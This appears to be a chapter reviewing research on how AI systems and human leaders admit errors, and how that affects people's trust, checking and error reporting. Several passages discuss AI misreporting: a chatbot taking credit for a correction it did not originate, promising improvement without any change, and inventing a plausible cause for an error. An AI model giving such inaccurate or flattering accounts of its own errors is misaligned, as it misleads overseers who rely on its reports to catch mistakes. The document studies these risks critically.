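| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, and the small differences could be due to chance. People rated Drew as significantly more credible when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixes the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. But people rated Drew's credibility only at the end, and every group received a correction, so the study can't show whether self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, raised it, or damaged it less than the other corrections did.

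Drew had made the same error in all three groups, and the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. The correction therefore didn't show that Drew could find its own mistakes, an ability that would make a chatbot more reliable and could justify the extra trust. Some people still took the correction as evidence of a general ability. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another said that knowing it could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more.

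Sen and Lee didn't give people a second false claim, so nobody knows whether those who trusted Drew more would have been easier to mislead. The comments make this a reasonable concern. They also suggest that designers should not let a system take credit for a correction it didn't originate. If another teacher found the grader's mistake, the message should say so, or the grader will seem better at catching its own errors than it is.

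The study also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected them (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when Dr. Kerry or the webpage delivered the correction. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport with users so that corrections work better, but they also cite research in which a social connection made people more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation. Rapport could therefore make a false correction more persuasive too. The three corrections also lowered belief about equally, so the case for building rapport to correct errors is weak.

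### A robot that noticed its failures, or half-noticed them

An AI can often detect only that something may be wrong. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a 2026 paper at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal tested how people respond to a robot in that position. Each of 54 people worked on six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns placing pieces. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot fail. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

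The robot reacted in one of three ways, and each person saw all three:

- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and added, "If any fixes are needed, please make them."
- It said exactly what had gone wrong and apologised. If it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, it also fixed the problem.

The researchers measured trust and perceived intelligence. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the failure rather than ignoring it. The vague admission did about as well as the full explanation and repair, with no significant difference. When the robot had only frozen, its reaction made no clear difference, perhaps because there was nothing to fix and some people took the pause for processing time.

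Tabatabaei and colleagues don't report how many people stepped in when the half-aware robot asked for help, so the experiment doesn't show whether the request improved oversight. In interviews, one participant said they felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not" when the robot ignored its failure, but that the request for help made it clear and simple what to do. Another was willing to help and felt more sympathetic towards the robot. A third thought the robot should have noticed and fixed the mistake itself.

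A misplaced piece could also leave people unsure whose mistake it was. One participant said of this kind of failure, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." Silence from the robot could add to the confusion. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, so people could reasonably have taken silence as a sign that the move was right. A teacher whose grader usually reports its errors could make the same assumption.

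The result is mildly encouraging for oversight, because asking people to check did not seem to reduce their trust in the robot much. This gives designers some reason to use a vague admission even if they worry that it will put people off. But with 54 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two admissions. People also didn't need expertise to notice a failure such as an empty gripper, whereas a wrong date in a summary looks just like a correct one. And because the robot admitted faults only after real failures, the experiment couldn't test whether people can tell a justified request to check from a needless one.

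Other robot studies reviewed by Tabatabaei and colleagues show that a design can repair trust while making oversight harder. Lane and colleagues found that robots restored trust more effectively when they corrected their mistakes without asking than when they waited for the user's approval. Waiting for approval gives a person the chance to stop a bad correction, so an overseer may prefer it even though it restores less trust. In a study by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response to its failure. A robot or chatbot should therefore promise improvement only if something about it has changed.

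### Conversational style and false information

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people believe false information more readily when a chatbot is chatty. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 477 people believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent one prompt from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found even blatantly wrong information more credible when the style was highly conversational.

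The experiment also varied whether people were warned about errors and whether they could check the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Some had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, and others had to click such a button before they could go on. The rest had no way to verify the answer. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when doing so was optional.

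This study comes closer than most to measuring watchfulness because it recorded whether people checked. But people who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with those who didn't may overstate the button's effect. The chatbot also gave everyone false information, so the study can't show whether the button would have made people doubt true answers too. Still, the weak result for the icon fits the evidence on general warnings, and a button that leads to evidence gives people a way to act on their doubts.

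### Could a human-sounding apology make people less careful?

Liao and Sundar's chatbot didn't apologise, so extending their findings from a chatty style to a warm apology is an inference. It is worth taking seriously because a warm apology is also conversational, and it arrives just when people are deciding whether to keep relying on the system. Based on a scripted correction, Drew's users judged its honesty and its ability to learn. One said that a small amount of misinformation made the chatbot feel more real.

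There are also reasons to doubt that the risk is the same. A chatty style makes people less likely to question an answer they have no reason to suspect, but after an apology they know the AI has just been wrong. In the *AI & Society* experiments, a simple apology from an AI failed to restore reliance, and in the TU Dortmund experiment a human-like response restored no more trust than an explanation and led to less continued use. In the experiment on medical questions, human-sounding hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" even made people more accurate.

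Warmth can also make people distrust a product, even when the company hoped it would protect the product. When Dr. Kerry corrected Drew, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

An apology's implied promise to improve is probably more of a problem than the word "sorry". Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists a commitment to reform among the features of a full apology. When a colleague says "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful", that is some evidence that she will be, but the same words from a chatbot usually mean little because one conversation does not ordinarily change the underlying model. A teacher who believes an AI grader's promise will check its work less, even though it is just as likely to repeat the error. No experiment has isolated this effect, but it would be easy to test by giving the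 same apology with and without the promise.

### What an AI should say after an error

If the aim is better checking, the AI should say what went wrong, what else the same fault may have affected, and what the person should check. The AI grader could write:

"I gave this exercise 5 when it should have got 8, because I took off points for using a method that isn't in the mark scheme. Six other exercises in this batch use the same method, and I may have marked them down too. Could you compare the method in each with the pupil's working? Nothing about me has changed since this mistake, so I may make it again."

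The second part of the message is the most valuable and the easiest to leave out. Suppose the batch has 60 other exercises and the grader has marked 12 of them wrongly, including four of the six that use the unusual method. The teacher can find four errors by checking those six, whereas she would have to check about 20 exercises at random to find as many. Naming the six also makes it harder for her to treat the first mistake as a one-off. Treating mistakes that way is a likely reason why explanations raised trust too far in Dzindolet's experiments.

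This all depends on the grader's account being true, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. If the grader can't tell what caused an error, it should say so instead of supplying a plausible reason. The half-aware robot's vague admission kept most of the trust that a full explanation did, so designers have little reason to fear an honest "I don't know why". The teacher should then recheck a random sample of the batch, since she doesn't know where other errors might be.

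The correction should also reach everyone who saw the original mark. Sen and Lee point out that retractions on webpages often miss the people who saw the original error, while a chatbot can correct a mistake in the same conversation. For the school, that means telling the pupil as well as the teacher. The message can include a short apology, as long as it doesn't replace the list.

As with highlights, the teacher may assume that every mark not on the list is right. In this example, eight of the other 54 marks, about one in seven, are still wrong. If the school has a measured error rate, the message should include it: "I have no particular reason to doubt the other 54 marks, but about one in seven marks like these is wrong."

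No study has tested a message that combines all these parts. A school could test one by sending some teachers the full message, others a bare correction, and others a correction with a warm apology. It could then compare how often each group catches errors and how often it challenges correct answers, counting errors with the same cause as the corrected one separately.

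## Why people report mistakes or stay silent

Overseeing an AI includes reporting its errors, but people often keep quiet about errors, even ones they didn't make. One idea from research on human teams is that people become more willing to report mistakes when their leaders admit to making mistakes themselves. The evidence for this is patchier than the idea's popularity suggests, and it is far from certain that an AI's admission would have the same effect.

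### More drug errors in better-led hospital units

The idea goes back to a surprising result about drug errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with good leaders and good working relationships to make fewer errors. She was also interested in how units catch them. In her opening example, an evening nurse discovers that a heart surgery patient has been getting the wrong drug. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription, and Edmondson argues that failing to notice such an error matters as much as making it.

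Edmondson studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. She separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

Contrary to her expectation, units where staff thought well of their nurse manager had higher rates of errors that harmed patients, or could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and their correlation with ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74. The correlations with ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships were almost the same. Sicker patients in the better-rated units did not explain the pattern.

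Edmondson concluded that people in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for errors. One nurse in the most authoritarian unit recalled being made to feel "on trial" by her manager after she had harmed a patient.

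Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. This is an early source of the idea that admitting fallibility invites others to speak. But the managers in the open units also coached their staff well and didn't punish errors, so we can't tell from the study what their admissions contributed.

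The best evidence for Edmondson's explanation is that the manager's coaching correlated more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than with errors that also turned up in the charts (0.31, not statistically significant). If well-led units had really made more errors, more should have turned up in their charts too.

That is a good argument, but it rests on only eight units. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also directly measured willingness to report, and its correlation with the error rate (0.55) was not significant. She acknowledges that her data can't separate errors made from errors detected, and that it is speculation to say open units make fewer errors.

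The 1996 paper doesn't use the term "psychological safety". Edmondson made it prominent with a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors, and teams that did more of it performed better. *Beyond Separate Emergence*, a paper on team learning, reports that later studies found a positive relationship between safety and learning in many different settings. Most of this research is correlational, though, so it may be that teams feel safe because they perform well and nobody has much reason to blame anyone.

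### Why a rising error count can be good news

An error appears in the records only if someone makes it, someone notices it and someone reports it:

reported errors = errors made × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose two hospital units look after similar patients:

| | Closed unit | Open unit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 75% |
| Share of noticed errors reported | 20% | 80% |
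| Errors reported | 10 | 36 |
| Errors nobody reported | 90 | 24 |

A hospital director who saw only the reports would conclude that the open unit was more than three times as dangerous. If she then pressed its manager to lower the figure, the easiest way would be to stop reporting errors. Edmondson points out that the teams most in need of improvement may be the least likely to bring up the errors they could learn from.

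A rising count isn't always a good sign, however. Later research on hospital nursing units linked better safety habits to fewer reported medication errors, perhaps because those units really made fewer. A count of reports doesn't show whether staff made more errors or reported more of them. To find out, the director needs a second figure that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as the error rate in a random sample of charts.

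Suppose teachers at a school with an AI grader report 5 wrong marks in one month and 15 in the next, after the school changes what the grader says about its mistakes. An examiner re-marks a random sample of exercises from each month. If the grader got about 20% of marks wrong both times, teachers have probably become better at noticing or reporting errors. If its error rate rose from 20% to 60%, the grader has become much worse, and teachers may be reporting the same share of errors as before.

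### Leaders who share criticism of themselves

*Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on leaders' openness. It compared leaders asking their teams for feedback with leaders telling their teams about criticisms and suggestions they had already received. Criticism a leader has received is slightly different from mistakes the leader has noticed without being told.

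"Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain" (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) examines whether leaders make their teams feel psychologically safer by seeking feedback or by sharing criticism they have already received. Among chief executives, both habits independently predicted how psychologically safe board members judged the top management team to be. But leaders may be more open because their teams already feel safe, so a field experiment randomly assigned leaders to share feedback or to seek it. Sharing had a positive effect on psychological safety a year later, but seeking did not.

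Two years after the experiment, Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees to find out why. Asking for feedback had worked at first, but according to Beasley, in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?*, most leaders then became defensive about the feedback or ignored it. Leaders who shared criticism, by contrast, had made a public commitment to keep doing so. Their employees started sharing criticism as well, and the practice became normal.

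The experiment deserves weight because it was randomised and its effect lasted a year, which is rare in this field. But it is limited as evidence about error reporting, because Coutifaris and Grant measured how safe people felt, and a team can feel safer without reporting more mistakes. The result also doesn't prove that sharing works better than asking, since one effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even when there is no reliable difference between them. In the interviews, people looking back gave a plausible explanation, but the interviews didn't test it.

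*Audit senior modeling fallibility* (Zhao, Emby and Sieweke, 2019) asked 266 junior auditors at two large Canadian accounting firms whether their seniors talked about having made and corrected errors. Juniors whose seniors did so thought more about their own errors and discussed them more openly. A separate survey of 353 employees in 95 teams found a similar link between leaders sharing their errors and team members doing the same.

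Neither survey shows that the leaders' openness caused anything. In a firm that treats errors sensibly, both seniors and juniors will probably talk about them, and juniors who are open themselves may remember more openness in others.

Zhao and colleagues found that juniors with more open seniors felt less *error strain*, meaning distress about making mistakes. They had expected lower strain to make juniors more willing to talk, but the juniors who felt more strain thought about their errors more and discussed them more. A senior's admission may therefore have encouraged discussion by giving juniors confidence that they could deal with errors, while also discouraging it by making errors seem less worrying. The overall association was still positive, but the strain result suggests that an admission can reassure people a little too much, which is also what critics worry about with AI disclaimers.

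### Feeling safe and speaking up

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports the largest experiment on psychological safety, which tested manager meetings rather than admissions of fallibility. The trial, run with Sandoz, then the generic medicines division of Novartis, covered 1,019 teams and more than 7,000 employees. Over six weeks in 2021, some managers received emails encouraging them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings about what mattered most to each employee, while others received emails encouraging meetings about obstacles to people's work. A control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

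Castro and colleagues' main analysis covered the 508 teams with enough survey answers. They measured psychological safety as average agreement, out of 100, with two statements about valuing different perspectives and feeling safe to share feedback. Meetings about employees' needs raised this score, initially about 83, by 1.8 points more than in the control group. The effect was small, at 16% of a standard deviation, but a few emails are also a very small intervention. In the third of teams that initially felt least safe, the effect was larger, at 4.4 points. Meetings about obstacles raised the average by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

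A separate company survey asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". The trial had no detectable effect on their answers. The estimate for the meetings about needs was close to zero (95% confidence interval roughly −1.6 to +2.1 points). The question concerned the whole company, and people may trust their own manager without trusting everyone above her. Edmondson similarly told Harvard Magazine that the differences she saw were at the level of small work groups, not whole organisations. This is a serious limitation for error reporting, because the person who can fix a problem often works elsewhere.

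Nobody in the Sandoz trial counted errors or error reports. The best experiment on what people do when they see a mistake comes from surgery.

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) describes a randomised trial with 55 medical students. The students learned on a simulator that they must burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them with lines such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he told every student to cut without burning. A student counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and didn't cut.

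In the encouraged group, 23 of the 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. A few sentences from the person in charge had a large effect on whether students stopped a dangerous mistake. The difference between the groups was 52 percentage points, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was about 30 points.

The trial can't show whether encouragement helps, because no group worked with a surgeon who neither encouraged nor discouraged them. Perhaps most students would have spoken up without encouragement, and the discouraging remarks silenced them. The paper's own conclusion is about the harm discouragement does. The surgeon also never said that he might be wrong, so the trial is evidence for inviting questions and only indirectly for admitting fallibility. And because he gave every student a wrong instruction, the trial can't show whether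 encouraged students would also have challenged correct ones. This matters because it can also be dangerous for trainees to question everything during an operation.

Speaking up during real operations seems to prevent harm. *Poor resident-attending intraoperative communication may compromise patient safety* describes a survey in which 38 trainees and 23 supervising surgeons answered questions about safety. About three quarters recalled an incident in which a trainee prevented an injury or other harm by speaking up. Respondents could not count the times a trainee saw something and stayed silent.

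### What it costs to own up

People have good reason to suspect that they will be penalized for being honest about a mistake. *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) measured this penalty in two laboratory experiments with real money.

In the main version, 264 people played in teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did tasks that look easy, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, but they made a mistake about half the time. Each worker privately learned whether she had made a mistake and could tell the team or keep quiet. The manager then chose between an ambitious project, which failed if anyone had made a mistake, and a safe one with a modest payoff. Afterwards the manager could deduct money from either worker.

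Workers hid 34% of their mistakes, even though hiding a mistake lowered everyone's earnings, including their own. Team members earned an average of €3.88 each when a worker disclosed a mistake and €2.17 when nobody did.

The managers' deductions partly explain this. As a group, workers did better when someone owned up. But a worker who confessed alone lost €0.54 on average, while a worker who had also made a mistake and let her teammate confess alone lost €0.09. Overall, disclosing a mistake cost a worker €0.18 more in deductions than hiding it. That is far less than the €2 she could gain if the manager switched to the safe project, so the workers can't have stayed silent only to avoid losing money. Sloof and colleagues suspect that many wanted to look competent, even to strangers in a laboratory.

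Their second experiment, with 144 people, allowed much larger deductions. Workers hid 43% of their mistakes. The penalty for disclosure was about the same size as before (€0.17) but not statistically significant, so the evidence for a financial penalty is weaker than the evidence that people hide mistakes. Baader and colleagues, who let managers fire workers, also found that managers punished people who disclosed a mistake.

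Surprisingly, workers didn't hide more mistakes when more money was at stake. They also didn't disclose more when they stayed in the same team for ten rounds, although their manager could have earned a reputation for leniency over that time. The share of mistakes they hid rose with practice, from about 30% at the start of a ten-round block to about 45% by the end.

The researchers also asked 243 people to imagine managing a factory where a mechanic had made a mistake. They said they would give a considerably bigger bonus to a mechanic who admitted the mistake in time than to one who said nothing before the machine broke down. In the laboratory, where managers had two workers to choose between, almost half the managers punished a worker who disclosed a mistake more heavily than workers who had stayed silent before a failure. The settings differed in several ways, but managers who say they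 value honesty should probably check what happens to the next person who admits a mistake.

Leaders have a different fear, that they will lose authority if they admit mistakes. Coutifaris and Grant concluded that sharing criticism did not jeopardise leaders' reputations as effective and competent. In a small experiment, however, 29 Finnish students and young professionals read about a leader who either admitted a mistake or spoke with confidence, and they rated the confident leader as significantly more competent. But they thought the leader who admitted a mistake was more trustworthy, and said they would be more willing to give that leader honest feedback.

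These findings may both be right. Employees who work with a leader every day have plenty of other evidence of competence, so hearing about a criticism may not change their opinion much, whereas readers of a short description can judge only by the mistake. Someone who is new to a job, or whose ability people already doubt, may therefore be judged more harshly for admitting a mistake than an established leader would be. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied how well people knew the leader. The evidence from twenty-nine people describing what they would do is also weak.

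### Fear and futility

People may stay silent because they fear the consequences or because they think speaking up would be pointless. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both produce silence, but they need different remedies.

Fear can stop people from reporting mistakes. Sloof and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a quarter of American construction workers had failed to disclose an injury, and fear of negative consequences was a primary reason. They also quote the panel that investigated BP's American refineries after the 2005 Texas City explosion. Many refinery workers believed that some incidents and near misses went unreported, partly because people feared blame or retaliation. Fear can vary between offices of the same company. Smith School of Business' *For Auditors, the Blame Game is the Losing Game* describes research by Gold, Gronewold and Salterio on accounting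 firms, where each office's culture largely determines whether a discovered error is punished or used to teach everyone who might repeat it.

Futility is less visible, because nothing bad happens to anyone who speaks. *Exploring the working environment of Hospital Managers* reports interviews in which many managers felt safe raising concerns but had little faith that anyone would act on them. One general manager would happily raise a concern with executives, but said of getting something done about it, "that responsibility firmly sits at my feet." This manager could score high on a psychological safety questionnaire without the problem showing up at all. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a review of research on nursing teams, lists both kinds of obstacle: intimidation and fear of punishment, and a lack of feedback.

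A simple model shows why the distinction matters. Someone will report an error when:

chance the report leads to a fix × value of the fix > effort of reporting + expected cost of blame

Suppose a fix would save a nurse an hour of trouble, the form takes ten minutes, and she dreads the likely blame as much as another twenty minutes of work. If one report in ten leads to a fix, reporting is worth six minutes to her and costs thirty. A promise that nobody will blame her cuts the cost to ten minutes, and she still won't report. If six reports in ten led to a fix, reporting would be worth 36 minutes, and she would do it even with the blame. (With a greater fear, such as losing her job, no realistic chance of a fix would be enough.)

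People don't actually calculate like this, and many report errors out of duty. But the model fits how leaders who asked for feedback behaved in Coutifaris and Grant's experiment. Some became defensive, which gives people a reason to fear speaking up, and some did nothing, which teaches people that speaking up is futile. An organisation that asks for reports implies that it will respond, so one that doesn't intend to respond might do better not to ask.

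### How pilots report their errors to NASA

Aviation has a reporting system that deals with both problems. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other pilots.

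The US Federal Aviation Administration began collecting reports of safety incidents in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

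A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report of what happened, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and may call her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her, and removes details that could identify her before adding the report to a public database. If several reports point to the same hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the people who can correct it. It also publishes a monthly bulletin in which pilots can read about one another's errors.

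The stamped strip is valuable because pilots who file reports get limited immunity. FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish people, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the altitude error another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed her report within ten days, the error was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of qualification, and she has had no other violation in the past five years.

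Confidentiality, immunity and the independent receiver make pilots less afraid to report, and the alerts and bulletins make reporting seem less futile, because pilots can see that somebody reads the reports and acts on them. The system's popularity is decent evidence that these measures work together, but nobody has tested them separately. Some pilots surely file mainly to get the immunity, which is good for safety if the reports are honest. The number of reports can't show how often errors happen, for the same reason that Edmondson's error counts couldn't.

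### What hospital reporting systems miss

Hospitals have reporting systems too, but these miss most of the harm patients suffer. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that they captured 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in hospital. In a 2011 study of three American hospitals, Classen and colleagues used several methods to identify 393 events that had harmed patients. A systematic search of the patients' charts found 354 of these, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

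Hospitals differ from aviation in some obvious ways. A nurse usually reports to her own employer, which also decides on her promotion. She often hears nothing back, and she may have little time. Researchers who followed 26 nurses in nine hospitals saw them run into a problem, such as missing supplies or information, almost once an hour. In 93% of cases the nurses found a quick fix and carried on. They did something about the cause in only 7%, and that includes cases where they just mentioned the problem to someone who might be able to help. The researchers had chosen hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing.

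But for about six in ten of all the harmful events the inspector general found, staff hadn't thought they were supposed to file a report, so fear and futility don't explain most of the missing reports. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but, for whatever reason, hadn't this time. A hospital could copy every protection that pilots have and still get no reports of those six in ten events. It would also have to tell staff, with examples, which events to report, and check a random sample of charts to see whether they did.

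## Speaking up in teams that include an AI

Some evidence suggests that people talk more openly about mistakes when their manager does. An AI grader that tells teachers "I got three marks wrong yesterday" might have a similar effect. Two experiments with a robot come closest to testing this. In both, people talked more with one another when the robot admitted mistakes and doubts, but neither experiment measured whether anyone caught or reported the robot's errors.

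### A robot that apologised to its team

In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (2018), Strohkorb Sebo, Traeger and colleagues gave 35 teams of three people a fourth member, a small humanoid robot called Echo. Each player built one section of a railway on a tablet, and the team won a round only if all four sections worked. Over 30 rounds, the game secretly made every player, including Echo, fail twice by disabling a piece they needed. Players could see only their own result and the team's, so someone who had failed could keep quiet about it. The experimenters also made admitting failure embarrassing by telling players the game was for children, who found it easy.

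In 18 of the teams, Echo ended each round with a "vulnerable" comment. After one of its failures, it said, "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." In other rounds it expressed doubt about its abilities, told a story about its soccer team or made a joke. In the other 17 teams, it made neutral comments, such as saying how many rounds were left, and never admitted a mistake.

| After a person's mistake | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot |
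|---|---|---|
| The person admitted failing, in words or gestures | 87% | 87% |
| The person explained the failure | 71% | 51% |
| The person apologised | 14% | 14% |
| Teammates consoled the person | 20% | 13% |
| People laughed together | 31% | 19% |

The vulnerable robot did not make people more likely to own up, perhaps because nearly everyone did so anyway, but it did seem to make them more likely to say why they had failed. Their explanations included "The game disabled the piece I needed!", which was true and let the team learn about a fault in the software. Overseers of an AI need this kind of information more than they need an admission of failure.

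The evidence for these effects is fairly weak. Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues compared 16 behaviours and found three significant differences (in explaining, consoling and laughing together), all with p-values of about 0.04. With 16 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if the robot had no effect, and none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also gives the same odds ratio and p-value for explaining and consoling, which may be a misprint. The two groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about psychological safety (5.62 and 5.53 out of 7). The researchers suggest that the questionnaire suits established work teams better than strangers.

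### Twice as much talking

In Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, 153 people in 51 groups played the same game for 30 rounds. This experiment added a condition in which the robot stayed silent at the end of each round. That helps to rule out one explanation for the earlier result, that the neutral robot had put people off talking. (One person had complained that its constant updates "really stressed me out".)

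People talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game with the vulnerable robot, 124 with the neutral one and 120 with the silent one. Neutral comments didn't seem to discourage talking, while vulnerable ones roughly doubled it. Most of the extra talk was between people. Across all the groups, people spent 178 minutes talking to their human teammates when the robot was vulnerable and 83 minutes in each of the other conditions. They also talked more as the game went on, and the increase was significantly steeper with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one. It was not significantly steeper than with the silent one.

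More conversation could help a team catch an AI's errors, because a doubt is more useful once others have heard it. But Traeger and colleagues measured how long people talked, so time spent laughing at the robot's jokes counted the same as time spent working out what had gone wrong. People described the groups with the vulnerable robot as more fun and positive, but not as more supportive.

The game also didn't let anyone oversee the robot. Only Echo's tablet showed whether its section had worked, so its teammates couldn't check it, and talking more openly couldn't help them catch more errors. It couldn't help them win more often either, because the game fixed the number of successful rounds in advance.

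The experiments also can't show which of the robot's comments mattered, because they combined admissions with jokes, encouragement and personal stories, any of which could have put people at ease. The two results may not be independent either, since the later experiment has the same game and the same two speaking conditions, and may include the earlier teams. Together, the results make it plausible that what a machine says can change how teammates treat one another, but they are much weaker evidence that an admission makes people better at overseeing the machine.

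### AI teammates who disagree

An AI's manner can also make people feel less safe. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people discuss a task by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human. In others, one or two members were AI systems that were either supportive, offering encouragement and agreement, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and disagreeing.

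People in groups with one contrarian AI and two humans rated psychological safety 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with a contrarian AI felt less safe than about three quarters of people in all-human groups. With two contrarian AIs, the drop was 0.88 standard deviations. A supportive AI didn't significantly change psychological safety, but it improved the quality of the discussion, as rated by researchers who didn't know which groups included an AI. A contrarian AI made the discussion worse.

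The researchers had not told participants that any of their teammates might be AI. People correctly identified 31% of the AI teammates and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI, so they could barely tell the difference. Many probably thought a rude stranger was criticising them. A teacher who knows the objections come from software might not mind them, or might mind them differently. The effect remained after Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well each person detected AI, but that adjustment does not show what would happen if everyone were told.

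Feeling less safe didn't always lead to worse answers. In one task, people ranked items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the cold, working alone before and after a group discussion. The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's. People with one contrarian AI and one other human improved about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. The disagreement may have made them think harder. But people with two supportive AIs also improved 0.62 standard deviations more than the all-human groups, so the AIs may simply have known more about survival.

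This gives designers of AI teammates a reason not to treat psychological safety as the goal. A team may catch more errors from a critical AI it dislikes than from an agreeable one it enjoys working with. Being agreeable or critical is different from admitting fallibility, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the AI admitted its mistakes.

### What carries over from a human leader

When a leader admits a mistake, she gives her staff evidence about how she will treat theirs, which matters because she influences their pay, promotion and reputation. An AI grader can't punish a teacher for objecting to a mark, so its admission can't reassure her in the same way. In the Greek experiment, teachers left more of an unfairly low mark uncorrected when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. This suggests that fear of the marker isn't the main obstacle, though the teachers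 would never have met the colleague and so may not have feared them either.

A teacher who objects to the AI grader may still fear how other people will react. The head who chose the grader may take her complaint as criticism of the choice, and colleagues may think she dislikes technology. If she reports that the grader has been marking one kind of answer wrongly for a month, someone may also ask why she approved those marks. These are inferences about how workplaces operate rather than experimental findings, but such obstacles are more plausible than fear of the software.

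An AI's admission could make this problem better or worse. A teacher can more easily tell the head "The grader said it wasn't sure, and it was right to doubt itself" than "The grader you bought is wrong." But if the grader asked her to check a mark and she approved it without looking, reporting the mistake two weeks later means revealing that she ignored the request. A clearer admission makes her look worse and gives her more reason to correct the mark quietly. A school that wants teachers to report old errors therefore has to promise not to use the grader's warnings against those who do.

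Staff may also copy a leader's openness, and the robot experiments modestly support the idea that they could copy a machine's. But a teacher who copies the grader's openness will talk about her own mistakes. The school also needs her to talk about the grader's mistakes, and she may not do that.

The information in an admission is the benefit that carries over best from human teammates to AI. A teacher who learns that an AI grader often misreads diagrams can check the diagrams, whether or not she feels any rapport with it. The admission only needs to be accurate to help her, even if the grader has no authority or feelings.

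Follow-through probably carries over least well to an AI. A leader who asks for criticism can change something, while an AI grader usually can't alter its own model or contact its developer. If it says "Please tell me if I'm wrong" and then repeats the same error the next week, teachers will learn that correcting it is pointless. Some of the leaders who asked their teams for feedback ignored it and had the same problem.

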